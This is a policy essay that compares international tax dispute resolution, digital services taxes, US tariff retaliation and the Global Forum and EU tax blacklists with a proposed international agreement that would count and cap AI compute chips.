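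States could opt out of some methods in the protocol but not its "core" ones. The African Group, India, China, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom wanted the mutual agreement procedure to be core. The African Group argued that a protocol on disputes would lose all relevance if states could opt out of its central procedure. The officials leading the talks confirmed that arbitration would not be core, but left open which other methods would be.

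Negotiators also disagreed about deadlines. The draft gives authorities 24 months. The Netherlands called this too ambitious, and India and Nigeria suggested three years. If tax officials with decades of practice want more than two years, states can't expect much faster results from using the same method for compute. A compute agreement would need either simpler questions or a default that applies from the first day.

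The August session left these points for the Nairobi session, which is scheduled to end on 11 December 2026. Three more sessions are due in 2027.

### Settling the count in advance

Companies can avoid some disputes with an advance pricing agreement, in which one or more tax authorities accept a method for pricing particular dealings over a fixed period. If both states sign, neither should later correct the price as long as the company keeps to the terms.

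These agreements take even longer than disputes. The OECD's *Advance Pricing Arrangement Statistics* show that authorities granted 943 in 2025, after an average of 40.2 months. Companies made 1,168 new requests that year, and 4,334 requests were pending at year-end. Demand in the United States reached a record, according to RSM's *APMA issues annual APA report* (2026), so companies evidently think the wait is worthwhile.

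An advance agreement about chips could be simpler because nobody would have to find comparable prices. For example, before the group built the dedicated data centre in B, A, B and D could agree that its 20,000 chips would count toward D for as long as D's developer had sole use of them. If the talks ran late, the group could install the chips under the default count. The secretariat should see every agreement, since two states might otherwise agree on a figure that was too low but suited them both.

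Agreements between two states would still not resolve a claim by a third. Amount A had a similar problem because the share that each market state may tax depends on figures for the whole multinational group. The Amount A convention therefore provides for certainty panels, in which tax officials from several states review a group's figures together. A group could ask a panel whether the rules cover it, seek advance approval of its method for locating customers, or submit its finished calculation for review. If the officials couldn't agree, a separate panel would choose among the proposed outcomes, and its choice would bind all the states in the convention.

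This is the best tax model for the 35,000 chips that three states claim, because a single decision would settle all the claims. But no group has used the panels, since the convention isn't in force. A&M Tax, an advisory firm, lists the many layers of certainty procedures among the features that made Amount A burdensome for companies and tax authorities. Compute panels could be less burdensome if they decided only which state has the primary count and left the memorandum entries to the ordinary reports.

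### Disputes about secret sites

All these methods depend on the authorities seeing the same evidence. In tax, the company usually gives it to both authorities because it wants the double taxation removed. Even so, governments guard their control over audits. The UN draft would let foreign officials at least observe joint audits, and Japan warned that this might conflict with national law in some states.

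B might rather let 5,000 chips at a military or intelligence site count twice than show A where they are and what they run. Under a ceiling, keeping that secret would use up 5,000 chips of B's allowance, which a government could easily decide to accept.

The secretariat could resolve some of these cases without seeing the site. Each state could submit its chips' serial numbers in encrypted form, and software could find the numbers that appear on two lists without revealing the rest. That would show that A and B had counted the same 5,000 chips, and the default rule could then assign them to B. Matching serial numbers wouldn't help with a claim based on use, because the states would have to compare records of who ran what on the chips, which are the records a government would least want to share.

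## When states act alone: digital services taxes and United States retaliation

Arbitrators and mediators can help only states that have signed a treaty providing for them. Several market states introduced digital services taxes instead of waiting for the stalled Amount A convention. These taxes take a percentage of the revenue that large digital companies earn from users in a state. Most of those companies are American, and the United States has responded with investigations and tariff threats since 2019. If talks on compute stalled for as long, a state like D would probably consider acting alone too.

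### How the taxes work

France introduced its tax in 2019 and Britain followed in April 2020. Under both, a company owes tax only if its revenue exceeds a worldwide threshold, which exempts small companies, and a local one, which exempts large companies that do little business in the state. The table also includes the EU-wide levy that António Costa, the president of the European Council, proposed in November 2026.

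| | France | Britain | EU proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| Worldwide threshold | €750 million from taxed services | £500 million from taxed services | €750 million in total revenue |
| Local threshold | €25 million | £25 million | €50 million in digital revenue |
| Services | Targeted advertising, platforms that connect users, sale of user data | Search engines, social media, online marketplaces | Online advertising, marketplaces, sale of user data |

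France calculates the taxable revenue of a service by multiplying its worldwide revenue by the French share of its use. If a company earned 10 billion euros from targeted advertising, and 5 percent of the people who saw the advertisements were in France, France would tax 500 million euros at 3 percent, and the company would owe 15 million. Companies normally locate people by their internet addresses, so people in France who use a VPN to appear abroad can reduce the revenue that France taxes.

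Britain's digital services tax depends on where users normally are. It counts a marketplace's revenue from a sale if either the buyer or the seller is a British user, but it applies to only half of that revenue if the other party is in a country with a similar tax. Together, the two countries tax the revenue once if both give this relief, and one and a half times if only Britain does. A state writing its own compute rule could include the same relief without waiting for a treaty.

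The French tax raised about 750 million euros in 2024. The British tax raised 358 million pounds in its first year and about 800 million in 2024–25.

Neither tax covers cloud computing. The cloud group could earn 15 billion euros a year from customers in D and owe nothing under a law like France's or Britain's, unless it also sold advertising or ran a marketplace for other companies' software.

### The case for the taxes, and who pays them

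Supporters of digital services taxes want states to be able to tax companies even where the permanent establishment test would not allow it. A social network may have millions of users in a state and no office there, and those users supply the posts, clicks and personal data that make its advertising valuable. Some EU diplomats also argue that these companies benefit enormously from the single market and pay too little tax, according to TechCentral.ie.

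The argument about users helps explain why the French and British laws leave out cloud computing. A developer that rents chips is an ordinary paying customer, and its work doesn't usually make the service more valuable to anyone else. D would have to base its claim to a share of compute on something else, such as the benefit its people get from the chips or the control its developers have over them.

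Critics object that the taxes fall on revenue instead of profit. Townhall's *Brussels’ Spending Ambitions Are No Excuse to Tax American Innovation* (2026), an opinion article against the EU levy, calculates that a 3 percent tax would take 60 percent of the profit of a company with a 5 percent margin. A company that made a loss could still owe tax. The cloud group's margin is 30 percent, so the same tax would take 10 percent of its profit on the taxed sales.

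Britain partly remedies this by letting a company with a low margin replace the 2 percent rate with 0.8 times its profit margin on the taxed services. At a margin of 1 percent it pays 0.8 percent of revenue, and if it makes a loss it pays nothing. This is a sensible correction, but it brings back some of the arguments about measuring profit that a tax on revenue was meant to avoid.

Companies have also tried to pass the cost on. After Britain introduced its tax, Amazon raised its fees for British sellers and Google added a 2 percent surcharge to advertising shown in Britain, as Townhall notes. These increases do not prove that customers bore the cost. If advertisers kept their budgets fixed and bid less for each advertisement to cover the surcharge, Google would collect no more money than before and would still owe the tax. Sellers on Amazon may have less choice, especially if they cannot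 reach as many buyers elsewhere.

This weakens the complaint that the taxes hurt American companies, because Amazon loses less when British sellers pay more of the tax. American officials can still object that the tax raises prices on American platforms but not on smaller rivals.

That objection depends mainly on the thresholds. None of the laws mentions nationality, and Costa says his levy targets no company or state, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). But a high threshold exempts many European competitors that sell similar services. A compute rule would probably face the same objection. A threshold of 1,000 accelerators for 30 days formally treats every company alike, but many of the companies above it would be American.

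### The tariffs of 2019 to 2021 and the truce

Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) investigate foreign trade practices it considers unfair. If it finds against a country, it can respond with tariffs or other restrictions. USTR opened an investigation of the French tax in July 2019. In December it concluded that the tax discriminated against American companies and proposed tariffs of up to 100 percent on French goods worth $2.4 billion a year. France then postponed collection while the two governments talked. In July 2020 USTR settled on a 25 percent tariff on goods worth $1.3 billion, but suspended it before it took effect.

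USTR was meanwhile investigating other countries. Crowell & Moring's *USTR Launches 301 Investigations into Digital Services Taxes* lists ten more targets, including Britain, India, Brazil and the EU. Some were only considering a tax. In early 2021 USTR found that the taxes in Austria, Britain, India, Italy, Spain and Turkey were discriminatory. That June it announced 25 percent tariffs on about 2.1 billion dollars of goods from the six countries and immediately suspended them for up to 180 days. The tariffs would have raised roughly 525 million dollars a year. USTR had said it wanted to collect about as much as American companies would pay in digital taxes.

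On 21 October 2021, two weeks after the Inclusive Framework agreed on its two pillars, the United States reached a truce with Austria, Britain, France, Italy and Spain. The five countries could keep their digital services taxes until Amount A took effect. If a company paid more under a digital tax than it would have paid under Amount A, it could later subtract the difference from its Amount A bill. For example, a company that paid France 30 million euros, but would have owed 20 million under Amount A, would get a credit of 10 million. In return, the United States dropped its tariffs. India and Turkey accepted similar terms in November.

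The truce let the Europeans avoid tariffs and keep collecting their taxes. In return, the United States got a credit for its companies and a promise that the taxes would end, but the credit was worthless unless Amount A took effect. The governments extended the truce to 30 June 2024 and then let it lapse, so the Europeans kept all the money and the United States was left only with the freedom to threaten tariffs again.

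The taxes probably made agreement in 2021 more likely, since Amount A offered American companies a way to get rid of them. It's hard to say how much difference the taxes made, because President Biden's government also wanted other countries to adopt the minimum tax, which was part of the same deal.

### Canada, India and Britain

Canada gave up its digital services tax under pressure from the United States. The tax took 3 percent of revenue, and the first payments, due on 30 June 2025, covered revenue back to 2022. On 27 June President Trump ended trade talks with Canada over the tax. Two days later Canada said it would cancel the payments and repeal the tax, and the talks resumed. But on 1 August the United States raised its tariff from 25 to 35 percent on Canadian goods not covered by the two countries' trade agreement with Mexico.

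India had a 6 percent levy on payments for online advertising and a 2 percent levy on foreign companies' online sales. The 2 percent levy was broad enough to reach cloud services. If D had the same levy, the cloud group would owe D 300 million euros a year. India ended the 2 percent levy in August 2024 and the 6 percent levy in April 2025, during trade talks with Washington. In August 2025 the United States put a 25 percent tariff on Indian goods anyway, then added another 25 percent because India bought Russian oil.

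Britain kept its digital services tax under its May 2025 trade deal with the United States, and the deal even lowered American tariffs on British cars.

These cases are too few to show that keeping a digital tax is the better strategy. Washington had other complaints against Canada and India, and the United States sells more goods to Britain than it buys. But repeal clearly didn't protect Canada or India from tariffs. The American threats may have worked better in France. The Korea Times (2026) reports that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, told Congress in April that France had held off on a proposal to raise its digital tax rate to 6 percent, and presented this as the kind of outcome he wanted.

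### The threats of 2026

The American government has also threatened to restrict services. On 16 December 2025, USTR accused the EU and some of its members of discriminatory taxes, fines and lawsuits against American service companies, according to ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reports that USTR also mentioned fees or restrictions on foreign services and named several European companies with access to the American market, including the software company SAP and the AI developer Mistral.

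In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs President Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. He had used that law to act quickly, whereas Section 301 requires an investigation of each country. By April USTR had Section 301 actions in draft, and *Digital services taxes target of draft Section 301 actions, USTR says* (Hubacker, 2026) reported that digital taxes were among their targets.

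On 26 June Trump wrote that any country that imposed a digital services tax would immediately face a 100 percent tariff on all its goods. He said this would override existing trade deals (CBS News, *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*). The threat came a day after the EU ratified its trade deal with the United States (Stan 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*).

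A legal update from the American Pet Products Association (2026), whose members import many of their goods, said it was unclear what authority the president could use to impose such a tariff after the Supreme Court's ruling. The scale had also changed since 2021, when USTR tried to match its tariffs to the digital taxes. The EU sold the United States more than 500 billion euros of goods in 2024, about a hundred times what the EU's proposed levy would raise in a year.

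Ordinary tariffs remain a realistic threat. On 24 July Trump announced a Section 301 investigation of the EU, mainly over its fines on American technology companies (CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). On 25 November USTR issued findings against the EU and 13 other economies for having too much manufacturing capacity. It proposed an additional tariff of up to 15 percent on EU goods, or 20 percent if it is dissatisfied with consultations or existing commitments (the National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!*, 2026). The findings don't concern digital taxes, but they give Washington a tariff it could raise during a dispute over those taxes.

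### The proposed EU levy

The European Commission proposed a 3 percent digital tax in 2018 but later shelved it to leave time for the OECD talks. European Council President António Costa revived the idea on 21 November 2026 to help pay for the EU's 2028 to 2034 budget. Infobae's *El presidente del Consejo Europeo propone gravar a las tecnológicas* (2026) lists the tax alongside proposed revenue from tobacco, electronic waste and carbon emissions.

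Two months earlier, only a small group of states thought a digital levy worth considering, while several others raised "geopolitical concerns", according to a note on the September budget talks reported by Euronews (2026). Then the Republicans did badly in the American midterm elections. InfoCom's *Σενάριο για ετήσιο ψηφιακό φόρο 5 δισ. ευρώ στην ΕΕ* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, says that Costa's initiative relied on the judgement that a weaker Trump was less likely to retaliate.

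Past American behaviour may have mattered as well. An unnamed EU diplomat quoted in To Pontiki's *Έτοιμοι για ευθεία σύγκρουση με Τραμπ οι Ευρωπαίοι ηγέτες* (2026) argued that Europe would suffer the consequences even if it didn't introduce the tax. Canada's and India's experience makes this view reasonable. A government that expects tariffs either way has little reason to back down when threatened.

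France, Italy, Spain and Denmark support a common EU levy. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, strongly opposes it, and Sweden, Malta and the Netherlands have reservations. Germany used to resist the idea but has become more open to it. Every member state must agree to a new EU tax, so Ireland alone could block it. A special summit in late November ended without a budget deal, and *In welche Richtung die Digitalsteuer gehen kann* reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz left early because he thought the proposed spending cuts were too small. Leaders are due to discuss the budget again at a summit starting on 17 December.

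Within Europe, both lobbyists for American companies and European technology groups oppose the levy, although an alliance of smaller digital firms supports it. Eleven industry associations warned EU leaders about retaliation. Commission vice-president Teresa Ribera has urged governments not to drop the plan and wants to invest part of the money in European cloud services and AI, according to UA.News' *Рибера призвала ЕС не отказываться от 3%-ного цифрового налога*.

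The Commission estimates that the levy would raise 5.9 billion euros a year at current prices, not counting AI companies. InfoCom reports, citing two officials who spoke to Politico, that the Commission is considering whether the levy could also cover AI companies. If leaders approve the plan in December, governments would negotiate the details in 2027.

The levy would probably already cover advertising shown inside a chatbot. Covering AI model subscriptions and chip rental would require a wider definition, which could tax the same computing twice. If a developer paid the cloud group 100 million euros for computing and sold the resulting AI service for 150 million, a 3 percent tax on both sales would come to 7.5 million, or 5 percent of the final price. A developer that owned its chips would pay only 4.5 million on the same sale. A wider levy should exempt either the computing or the finished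 service, much as a chip count should include only the operator's report.

### If a state acted alone on compute

State D hosts no chips, but its customers provide half of the cloud group's revenue. It could pass a law requiring cloud companies to report their chips and large customers in order to sell there. France and Britain already make foreign companies report revenue by user location as a condition of doing business, so such a rule seems feasible without a treaty. It would also give the other states some reason to negotiate, because the group would rather fill in one common form than four different ones.

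The main danger is how A could retaliate. The United States answered France's digital tax by threatening tariffs on French wine and handbags, but it didn't threaten to cut off French users from American search engines. A could order the group to stop selling computing to D, which would lose the use of 50,000 accelerators and have none at home to replace them. If A were the United States, it could also restrict exports of new chips, as it already does under its November 2026 export rule. Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States can reach about three-quarters of the world's compute, so D might have few alternatives.

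Host states are in a stronger position than market states. B could answer a threat from A by cutting the power to 40,000 chips, although the group would then avoid B when it chose its next site. D would be better protected if companies from two rival states could each meet its needs, because neither government could then punish D without sending business to the other. But if those two states agreed to act together, the others would have very little bargaining power.

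Market states introduced digital taxes, and the companies' home state, the United States, retaliated. On compute, the United States has acted first and taken most of the unilateral action so far, through the AI Diffusion Framework and later export rules. These rules partly make up for the lack of a treaty. They give other governments a reason to seek an agreement that secures their supply of chips, but the United States has less reason to accept one because it can already enforce much of what it wants.

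The comparison with tax also fails because a compute ceiling is meant to provide security, not revenue. France collects its 750 million euros whether or not other states have a similar tax. But if B alone allowed the group only 20,000 accelerators, the group could move the other 20,000 to C. The world's total compute would not change, and B would lose half of its data centre business. A state acting alone can therefore learn more about compute, but it can't do much to limit the world's total.

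A might also welcome some limits that D imposed on itself. If D capped its own developers' training runs, A might see a smaller risk and a weaker competitor. By contrast, when France taxes American companies, they lose profit and the American government loses tax revenue, so it has a reason to object. Retaliation against D is more likely if D's rule restricts A's companies, or if A thinks D is using safety as an excuse to help its own industry.

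The 2021 truce would be hard to copy for the same reason. It let governments keep collecting the disputed taxes because they could settle the difference later with a credit. A later credit could not undo a training run, because the developer would already have the model. A truce on compute would have to limit new chips or large training runs while the talks continued, or the side that built fastest would gain most from delay.

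## Bringing in states that do not cooperate

The United States aimed its tariff threats at states that had adopted a tax rule. Tax authorities also have to deal with states that refuse to adopt one, such as a haven whose banks won't disclose who owns an account. A compute agreement would have the same problem if C let the cloud group install chips but kept no register and turned inspectors away. Governments responded to banking secrecy with a common standard, reviews by other states, and lists of states that don't meet the standard.

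### How the Global Forum works

The Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes checks whether states can and do share tax information. It had 173 members in June 2026, according to the OECD's *Scope, methodology and cumulative progress in the first round* (2026). The forum also monitors three non-members that it considers relevant, so a state can't escape scrutiny just by not joining.

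Its older standard covers exchange on request. A tax office in D that is investigating someone can ask C who owns a company, what its accounts show or what is in its bank account, and C must be able to find out and reply. But D has to suspect someone before it can ask. In 2024, 139 jurisdictions reported using this system, with requests about at least 32,000 taxpayers, according to the OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025).

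The automatic standard, the Common Reporting Standard, removes that limit. Banks and other financial institutions identify customers who are tax resident abroad and report their accounts every year, and the tax authorities exchange the reports. The OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025) says that 116 jurisdictions have started these exchanges. In 2024 they covered over 171 million accounts worth nearly 13 trillion euros. The forum expects every member to take part except developing countries without a financial centre.

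Reviews of information exchange on request have two parts. Phase 1 examines the law, for example whether companies must record their real owners. Phase 2 examines practice, including how quickly officials answer requests and whether the state enforces the law. The forum then rates the state Compliant, Largely Compliant, Partially Compliant or Non-Compliant.

Gabon failed its peer review in April 2026, largely because it had never brought into force the main multilateral convention on tax cooperation, which it signed in 2014, so 140 potential partners couldn't send it requests, according to the OECD's *Global Forum releases new peer reviews on transparency and exchange of information* (2026). Of the 135 jurisdictions with full reviews by July 2026, however, 91 percent were Compliant or Largely Compliant, 6 percent Partially Compliant and 3 percent Non-Compliant, as the OECD's *Cook Islands,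 Namibia and Tanzania receive positive ratings on transparency* (2026) reports.

Between full reviews, the forum follows up on its recommendations. Its secretariat compares a state's own assessment of how well it has addressed them with comments from other members. A panel of 11 experts advises on difficult cases. If a state has made no real progress on a recommendation after three years, it must provide a schedule and report every year. By June 2026, the OECD's *Enhanced Monitoring Report on the Implementation of the Standard on Transparency* (2026) listed 17 recommendations in 10 jurisdictions under this closer follow-up.

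The follow-up is a desk exercise and doesn't normally change a rating. A state that wants a better rating must request a new in-depth review, which usually includes a visit. This prevents states from raising their ratings with unproven promises, but it also makes ratings slow to change. Vanuatu was rated Partially Compliant from 2019 until it was upgraded in 2026, longer than the four years over which the cloud group writes off a chip.

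### The EU list

The forum has few penalties of its own. The European Union adds some through its list of non-cooperative jurisdictions, which it created in December 2017 and revises twice a year. A group of officials from member states assesses jurisdictions outside the EU, and finance ministers approve the list.

The criteria fall into three areas:

- **Transparency.** A jurisdiction should exchange account information automatically, have a Global Forum rating of at least Largely Compliant for requests, and take part in the multilateral convention.
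- **Fair taxation.** It should have no harmful tax regimes, and shouldn't help companies attract profit without real activity there.
- **Action against profit shifting.** This includes adopting the country-by-country report.

If a jurisdiction that falls short promises to reform by a deadline, the EU usually puts it in Annex II, often called the grey list, instead of on the main list. For example, the Council of the EU's *Council conclusions on the revised EU list of non-cooperative jurisdictions* (2026) gave the British Virgin Islands until 15 February 2027 to obtain a new Global Forum review.

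EU member states must take defensive measures against listed jurisdictions, as Wahl notes in the journal *eucrim*. In Luxembourg, a company may lose its tax deduction for interest and royalties paid to companies in those jurisdictions. At a tax rate of 25 percent, losing the deduction on a 10 million euro royalty would cost the payer 2.5 million euros. Germany has a law against tax avoidance through listed jurisdictions, and certain payments to them must be reported, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Tax Blacklist (October 2026)* (2026).

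The latest revision, on 9 October 2026, moved Panama and Vietnam from the main list to Annex II. The Brussels Times' *EU tax blacklist shrinks as Panama and Vietnam exit after reforms* lists the eight jurisdictions that remain: Russia, Palau, Vanuatu, three American territories (Guam, American Samoa and the US Virgin Islands) and two British ones (Anguilla and the Turks and Caicos Islands). Vanuatu remains on the main list despite its better Global Forum rating, because the EU also objects to its offshore structures.

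### How Vietnam got off the list

In November 2025 the Global Forum published a review that rated Vietnam below Largely Compliant, and the EU listed Vietnam in February 2026. In July, officials from the forum's secretariat visited Vietnam for five days, and the country adopted two reforms to make information about companies' real owners easier to obtain, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Global Forum helps Vietnam strengthen tax information exchange*. The forum then granted a new review, and the EU moved Vietnam to Annex II while it waits for the result.

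Vietnam's reforms closely followed its listing, but the penalties had little time to take effect. Dimitrova (2026), in *Official Publication Of The Newly Updated EU List Of Non-cooperative Tax Jurisdictions*, explains that Luxembourg's deduction rule normally uses the list in force on 1 January. Vietnam joined the list after that date in 2026 and left before the following 1 January, so payments to Vietnam never lost their deduction under this rule. The threat of penalties, the damage to Vietnam's reputation and the EU-funded technical help probably all mattered more than the penalties themselves.

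Panama's case is less encouraging. Maurice reported in *EU states loosen grip on tax havens* that Panama and seven other jurisdictions came off the first list in January 2018 because they had promised reforms. The EU put Panama back in February 2020, and it stayed for more than six years. Under a compute ceiling, a promise is a weak reason to lift a penalty, since a developer could finish several training runs before anyone learned that the government had not kept its word. A state that has promised reforms but not yet made them should therefore be allowed to keep its existing chips but not to install more.

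### Whether money came home

Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, studied what happened after the G20 pressed tax havens in 2009 to sign treaties to exchange bank information on request. They used confidential data from the Bank for International Settlements on how much the residents of each country hold in each haven's banks, and compared deposits covered by a new treaty with deposits that weren't. A treaty between, for example, France and Switzerland reduced French deposits in Switzerland by about 11 percent. Savers mostly moved the money to havens that had no treaty with their own country instead of bringing it home, so the least cooperative havens gained deposits.

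A Swiss account that a French saver holds through a Panamanian company appears in the data as Panamanian, so some of the apparent movement could be only a change in formal ownership.

Automatic exchange covers far more pairs of countries, which leaves fewer places to move money. In *Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard*, Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020) estimated that automatic exchange reduced foreigners' deposits in offshore centres by 11.5 percent. They also found signs that some of the money moved to the United States, which hasn't adopted the standard. The OECD cites research showing a 20 percent fall in financial investments held in international financial centres, which it links to automatic exchange. It also credits voluntary disclosure programmes and other measures against offshore evasion with over 135 billion euros in extra tax, interest and penalties. But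 some of that money might have come in without the standard.

The evidence on lists is thinner. *Did Blacklisting Hurt the Tax Havens?* (Kudrle 2009) looked for changes in banking activity after the OECD began naming havens in 2000, and found no substantial and consistent effect. The main figure for changes in law comes from the EU itself. Zdravko Marić, then Croatia's finance minister, said that 49 of the about 70 countries in the process had carried out the necessary reforms (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Taxation*). Nobody knows how many would have reformed anyway, especially since the OECD was asking for many of the same changes.

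Chips are harder to move than deposits, but a compute agreement could push them towards the least cooperative state. Suppose B accepts inspections, C refuses, and the group reacts as French savers did, moving 11 percent of its chips from B to C. C would then have 14,400 accelerators instead of 10,000, and inspectors would know less than before about the 4,400 that moved. Customers could move even faster by renting from a cloud company in C, because no chips would need to be shipped. An agreement between only a few host states could therefore make the world's compute harder to monitor.

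### Objections to the lists

Critics say the lists spare powerful states. International Tax Review's *EU plays it safe with tax blacklist* argued that the first EU list left out known tax havens. Türkiye is a more recent example. In February 2026 the Council of the EU regretted that Türkiye had made no progress on exchanging account information with one member state, and cited ten earlier sets of conclusions on the subject going back to 2021. Türkiye remained in Annex II, and was still there after the October revision, according to Báo Gia Lai's *EU đưa Việt Nam ra khỏi danh sách* (2026).

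The EU did list Russia, a large country, but the two were already in a much larger conflict, so the EU had little to lose by listing it. The case of Türkiye suggests that the EU is more flexible about deadlines when a partner matters to it for other reasons.

The United States is a bigger exception. FATCA, an American law passed in 2010, requires foreign banks to report their American customers or face a 30 percent tax on certain payments from the United States. The United States sends some information back to partner countries, but usually not account balances or the names of the people behind foreign companies. The EU lists American Samoa, Guam and the US Virgin Islands partly or wholly because they don't exchange account information automatically, but the United States itself is in neither annex of the list.

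American officials can point out that FATCA came before the common standard and gave other governments a model for it, but this doesn't explain why the United States should receive more information than it gives. The exception also weakens the standard, because a large and safe financial centre is an attractive place to hide money. A similar exception for compute would be worse. If A required reports on every chip abroad but supplied only partial reports on its own 50,000, the other states couldn't check half of the group's accelerators.

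Another complaint is that the EU judges outsiders but not its own members. EU members are reviewed, but those with poor ratings don't face the defensive measures that outsiders do. The officials who prepare the list also monitor tax measures inside the EU, RegFollower reports, and the Global Forum reviews EU states like any others. International Tax Review's *Cyprus and Luxembourg fail compliance tests on information exchange, says OECD forum* shows that the Forum has failed two of them. A compute agreement should apply the same consequences to its members as to outsiders, or outsiders will see the ratings as a way to protect the members' own data centres.

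The objection about formal compliance is the best supported, and much of the evidence comes from the forum. It found that 97 percent of the 118 jurisdictions it assessed had satisfactory laws on automatic exchange. When it examined practice in 108 jurisdictions, it rated only 68 (63 percent) as on track, with 19 Partially Compliant and 21 Non-Compliant. Yet when the EU accepted commitments from Jordan and Montenegro on automatic exchange, it asked for a positive finding on their laws.

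A similar gap appears in the recommendations on requests. Of the 217 that the forum had followed up by June 2026, 141 concerned practice and 76 concerned law. The forum publishes these weaknesses, and in 2023 it began a second round of reviews of automatic exchange that includes visits to each jurisdiction. An overall grade can still hide a serious fault, so a state that refuses chip inspectors shouldn't be able to make up for it with an excellent registration law.

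### A peer review for chip registers

The parties to a compute agreement could adapt this procedure. The standard would require each state to keep a register of chips and their owners and operators, admit inspectors, punish false reports and protect confidential data.

A compute standard should include automatic exchange of information from the start, because a request helps only if another government already suspects a particular site. Its time limits would also have to be much shorter than those for tax. The OECD's *New Global Forum report highlights global progress on transparency* says that 39 monitored jurisdictions received more than 18,000 requests in 2023 and 2024 and answered 84 percent within six months, in line with the standard. A developer could complete two 90-day training runs in that time, so a compute standard should probably allow days or weeks.

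Reviewers would first read the law and then test the register. They could pick 200 serial numbers from chip makers' sales records and ask to see those chips, which would reveal any that had disappeared. They could also pick 200 chips in the data centre and look for them in the register, which would reveal any that nobody had declared. States that export chips could report whether their sales match the reviewed state's figures, filling the role that other tax authorities have in the Global Forum.

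Reviewers should assess any state with more than, for example, 1,000 accelerators, even if it hasn't joined. If the state refused a visit, they could use sales records and satellite images instead, and count the refusal as a failure on inspections.

| Rating | Typical finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | The register matches the chips, and inspectors have access | None |
| Largely Compliant | Small errors or late reports | A deadline and yearly updates |
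| Partially Compliant | Gaps in the law, or long delays for inspectors | No net increase in chips until the state fixes the fault |
| Non-Compliant | Undeclared clusters, or no access | No new chips, and no large cloud contracts for the state's developers |

The last consequence needs care because it could harm ordinary users. The threshold suggested earlier, 1,000 accelerators for 30 days, would not affect hospitals and small firms but would stop a developer in C from training a large model in A's data centres.

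Suppose C is rated Non-Compliant. The group keeps its 10,000 chips there but can't replace them. If chips wore out as fast as the group writes them off, and their ages were evenly spread, C would have 7,500 after one year and 5,000 after two. Real chips often last longer, so the pressure on C would build slowly. The agreement could add to that pressure by counting C's chips toward A, the parent state, until C cooperates. A would then have a reason to press the group to leave C.

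### What gave the tax lists force

Tax havens depend on access to larger countries' financial markets. A bank in a small haven needs correspondent banks in New York, London or Frankfurt to make payments, and its customers need to invest in large markets. FATCA used this dependence by taxing payments to banks that refused to report. The EU's defensive measures work similarly, by making companies in Europe pay more to deal with a listed jurisdiction.

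It also helped that most places that refused were small. Seven of the eight jurisdictions now on the EU list are small states or territories. The United States, by contrast, has stayed outside the automatic standard for more than a decade without facing a comparable penalty.

Control over chip supply gives more leverage over states like B and C. A tax haven can look for another bank, but a few firms dominate the supply of advanced chips, so a state that loses access to them has few other sellers. Chips also lose value quickly, so a government that wants to stay competitive has to keep buying them.

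Control over chip supply has less effect on chips that are already installed, and smugglers can weaken it further. More importantly, it doesn't work against the states that have it, because other states can't stop them from getting chips that their own companies design. The United States has already used its influence to obtain an exemption from much of the minimum tax, and it could demand easier treatment under a compute agreement too.

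The states that control supply would also decide whether to enforce a poor rating. If B were a close military ally of A, A might keep selling to B. The parties could reduce this risk by making the sales ban automatic unless a large majority voted against it. The World Trade Organization similarly adopts its panels' rulings unless its members decide by consensus not to. A could still sell to B, but only by openly violating the ban.

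China is the other difficulty, because it has its own AI chip makers. If China stayed out, a state cut off under the agreement could buy from Chinese companies, even if their chips were less powerful. The ban would then push business towards the supplier with the weakest rules, much as the early treaties pushed deposits towards the least cooperative havens. Threatening to cut off chip sales therefore works only if both the United States and China take part, and neither the Global Forum nor the EU list has provided a way to compel a state of that size.
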